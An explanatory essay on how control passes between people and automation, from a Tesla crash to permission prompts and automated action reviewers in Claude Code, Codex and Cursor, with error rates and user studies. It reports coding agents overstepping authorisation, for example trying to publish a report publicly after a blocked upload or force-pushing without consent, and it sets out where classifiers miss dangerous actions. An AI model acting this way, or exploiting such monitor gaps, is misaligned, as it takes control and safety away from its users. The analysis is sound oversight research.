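### A driver with a foot on the accelerator

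The opposite fault occurs when a car gives way to a driver whose input is wrong. On 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released in July, found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but manually overrode it before the crash. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, and the car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

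The driver told police about passing out while using the automation. In *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, Condon (2026) reads the NTSB's findings as suggesting that the software was not to blame. That is a fair account of what made the car accelerate, but a designer must also decide whether a car that can detect a house in front of it should obey a fully pressed accelerator.

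Regulation 157 gives only a partial answer. The systems it covers could not operate on a residential street. On a motorway, flooring the accelerator without holding the wheel would not switch the system off, and the car would have to stay within the rules on speed and distance while it requested a takeover. This would help if the driver had slumped onto the pedal. Flooring the accelerator with both hands on the wheel would switch the system off. The car could suppress the input if it detected an imminent collision, but the regulation does not require this. Once the system is off, any remaining protection depends on the car's separate emergency systems.

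A stricter rule would need its own safeguards. Drivers sometimes need to accelerate hard to clear a junction when a lorry is approaching, and a car that mistook a shadow for a wall and refused to move would trap them there. Limiting speed is less risky than refusing to move. If the Katy car had capped the driver's override at 40 mph, it would have reached the house with less than a third of the kinetic energy it had at 70 mph.

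## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands on someone's computer. It originally checked with its user far more often than Regulation 157 requires a car to check with its driver. In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, the agent can read the project's files freely, but it pauses before it changes most files, runs most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or connects to the network. The user reads the proposed action and approves or rejects it. Each prompt is a brief transfer of control, because the agent hands over one decision and continues once it has an answer.

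Manual mode, like Boeing's safety assessment, rests on the assumption that the person will respond well every time. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second language model, called the classifier, makes most permission decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode became the starting mode on several subscription plans in August. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

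### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that users approved 93% of prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most proposed actions are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more informative. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and the rule was often broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

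*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who knew of none.

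People can also become less careful as they repeatedly review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked reviewers of agent-written code. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least 5 percentage points, 65% approved more over time, and the effort they put into comments suggested that the increase came from habit rather than well-founded trust.

Approving a prompt is an act of reliance, so it is weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. An agent that treated approvals as signs of trust, as the robot arm treated the absence of interventions, would raise its estimate of a tired user's trust with each prompt they clicked through.

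### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Claude Code allows actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and applies any specific permissions the user has set.
2. It allows edits to files in the project folder, on the grounds that users can review and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

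Very broad permissions stop applying in auto mode, since they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If an action is flagged, the classifier examines the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides.

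The classifier receives mainly the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands and web searches, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. But without those results, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent proposes cancelling a job by number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

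When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next.

Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the person gets permission prompts again. If the person approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

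### The error rates in March

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
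| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system much less annoying but also less safe. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. This trade is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. A needless block usually leads to just one retry, so the trade may well be worthwhile if the missed action deletes a test file, but hardly if it deletes a customer database.

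The 17% figure is also imprecise. It corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of earlier work. Under the current documentation, "you can force-push" counts as consent only if the user also names the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite.

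Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, so its value depends on how carefully people check in practice.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

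They rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier alone caught 800, and people alone caught 6. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, and having the person review every action would bring back all the prompts that cause fatigue.

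People were also less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed, probably because some commands were hard for both to recognize as harmful. People caught 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the two sets of errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6.

The share of dangerous commands that people rejected also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

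### What the fallback to manual approval is worth

These results cast doubt on the rule that returns control to the person after repeated blocks. The trigger depends only on the classifier's decisions, not on how well the person would decide.

The two thresholds respond to different problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty false alarms. The chance of three unrelated false alarms in a row is about one in 16 million, so three blocks in a row almost always have a common cause. Either the agent keeps attempting something dangerous, or the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems and keeps blocking something harmless. Anthropic considers missing information the usual cause.

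Asking the person makes sense if the classifier lacks information that the person can supply. But if the action is dangerous, the person may approve it and undo a correct block. The testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier had blocked, or 85%, and a fallback prompt is likely to concern a command of this kind.

Auto mode may improve people's attention by asking them less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its example, a reviewer reads each request carefully when a system asks five times a day, but approves a malicious action buried among the requests when it asks five hundred times. The paper models fatigue and does not test it on people. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

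A person returning to an auto mode session may also know less about it than someone who has approved every step. The agent may have worked for hours, and its user, like Bainbridge's operator called in by an alarm, has to work out what has happened. But a prompt that follows three blocks is unusual, so people may take it more seriously than the testers took theirs, though the experiment did not test this.

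Suppose that one fallback prompt in ten concerns a dangerous action, and that people approve 83% of the dangerous actions and 97% of the harmless ones. Asking is then better than refusing only if the harm from a dangerous action is less than about 10.5 times the benefit of a harmless one. That may be true when the action affects a scratch file, but not when it affects a production database (one that a live service depends on). The off-switch game involved the same trade-off.

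Unlike a car at 130 km/h, the agent can usually wait. Nothing happens to the user's files while a prompt stays unanswered, so the person can take ten minutes to investigate. Refusing the action is also a much safer fallback than stopping in a motorway lane.

Some sessions run with nobody available to approve actions. Under Anthropic's rules in March, such a session ended when it reached either threshold. Under the current rules, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This avoids relying on an absent person, but gives a persistently overeager agent more chances to find an action the classifier will allow.

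### How far the experiment can be trusted

Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. With so many testers, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the testers differed from typical users because they were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. A developer who sees a command to delete six months of work has a stronger reason to read it. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment, so readers have to consider the 89% alongside false-alarm rates measured elsewhere.

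Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This shows that they don't approve everything, but the 39% is not a detection rate, since people often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission prompt may show only a line of code, so clearer prompts might help people make better decisions.

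People did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance about spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

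Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, the automated reviewer about 54%, and the rules about 40%. The gap between people and the automated reviewer is small for groups of this size. In Anthropic's experiment people did far worse than the reviewer, and that clearly did not happen here. Yan's participants faced only 18 prompts, which described the actions in everyday terms. Both differences would help them, although Yan did not test either separately.

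The rules did badly because people mostly didn't decide in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The sessions were not a random sample of users' work, and a language model graded the harm. Users also choose which mode to work in. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode when working on production systems, to check each step by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more of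 the riskiest work, and more harm, even if people review it well.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### How trust shows in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

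An estimate based on approvals would indicate that these users' trust had grown, while the robot arm's planner would estimate from the interruptions that their trust had fallen. Anthropic suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A new user can reject an action at the prompt and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

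Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. The default settings also required new users to approve actions, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked. And people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

An interruption also doesn't show that the user was watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who interrupt for these reasons are at least following the work, but they may still miss a harmful command that runs in a fraction of a second.

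The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This increase fits the decision rule if the agent asks when its chance of success is low. However, Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

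Auto mode may have changed this pattern, because it encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The person then no longer sees most of the routine prompts, or some of the questions the agent would have asked when it was uncertain. Vorwerck reports that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

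### Reviewers from OpenAI and Cursor

Other companies have also replaced human approval with automated review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a small model that can open the project's files before it decides whether to allow an action (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*).

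| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Actions that the sandbox or existing permissions do not cover |
| What it can use | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages, command results and read-only checks | The context of the action and the project's files |
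| How much it blocks | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| When the person is interrupted | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | In about 3 of 10,000 actions | At least once in about 7% of chats |

These blocking rates don't show which reviewer is best, because each reviewer judges a different set of actions. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer alternative for 4 of the denied actions and stops to ask the user about the other 3, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

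OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour. In March, Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of real cases, which may be harder to recognise. Cursor's developers ran the same cases repeatedly. If the model allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear.

Codex relies less on the user after repeated denials. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. If the user and the reviewer made the same errors as in Anthropic's experiment, this second check would stop most of the dangerous commands that a tired user approved. It would also frustrate a user who had good reason to overrule the reviewer.

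Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products' resistance to prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Codex's reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so most of the difference came from the models rather than the reviewers. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

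### Permissions that users never spell out

Automated reviewers have trouble with requests that don't specify what the agent may touch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed far more unauthorised actions than it had in Anthropic's tests, though they stress that the results are not directly comparable.

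In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced most such errors in Claude Code and two other products to limits that the user had never stated. A request to delete old files, for example, may not say whose files. Stronger models did not reliably help, because reasoning cannot recover a rule that only the user knows. Stating the limits reduced both missed dangers and needless blocks, and the agents themselves then stayed within the limits. However, the researchers wrote complete and correct limits for every task, which few users would manage.

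Manual approval can work better than a classifier when the person knows something they never told the agent, such as that a colleague owns the files. This requires a prompt that makes clear which files would be affected and a person who reads it carefully.

Users can state some limits in advance. If they tell Claude Code not to push code to a shared repository, the classifier blocks attempts to do so until they lift the restriction. However, the classifier checks the conversation for the instruction each time, and Claude Code may drop the instruction when it shortens a long conversation. Only a rule in the user's settings guarantees the limit, and that rule applies in every mode.

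Some companies already limit what Claude Code can do on its own. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use settings to forbid the most dangerous commands, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Wu and colleagues asked in a survey what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers described similar protections: limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions.
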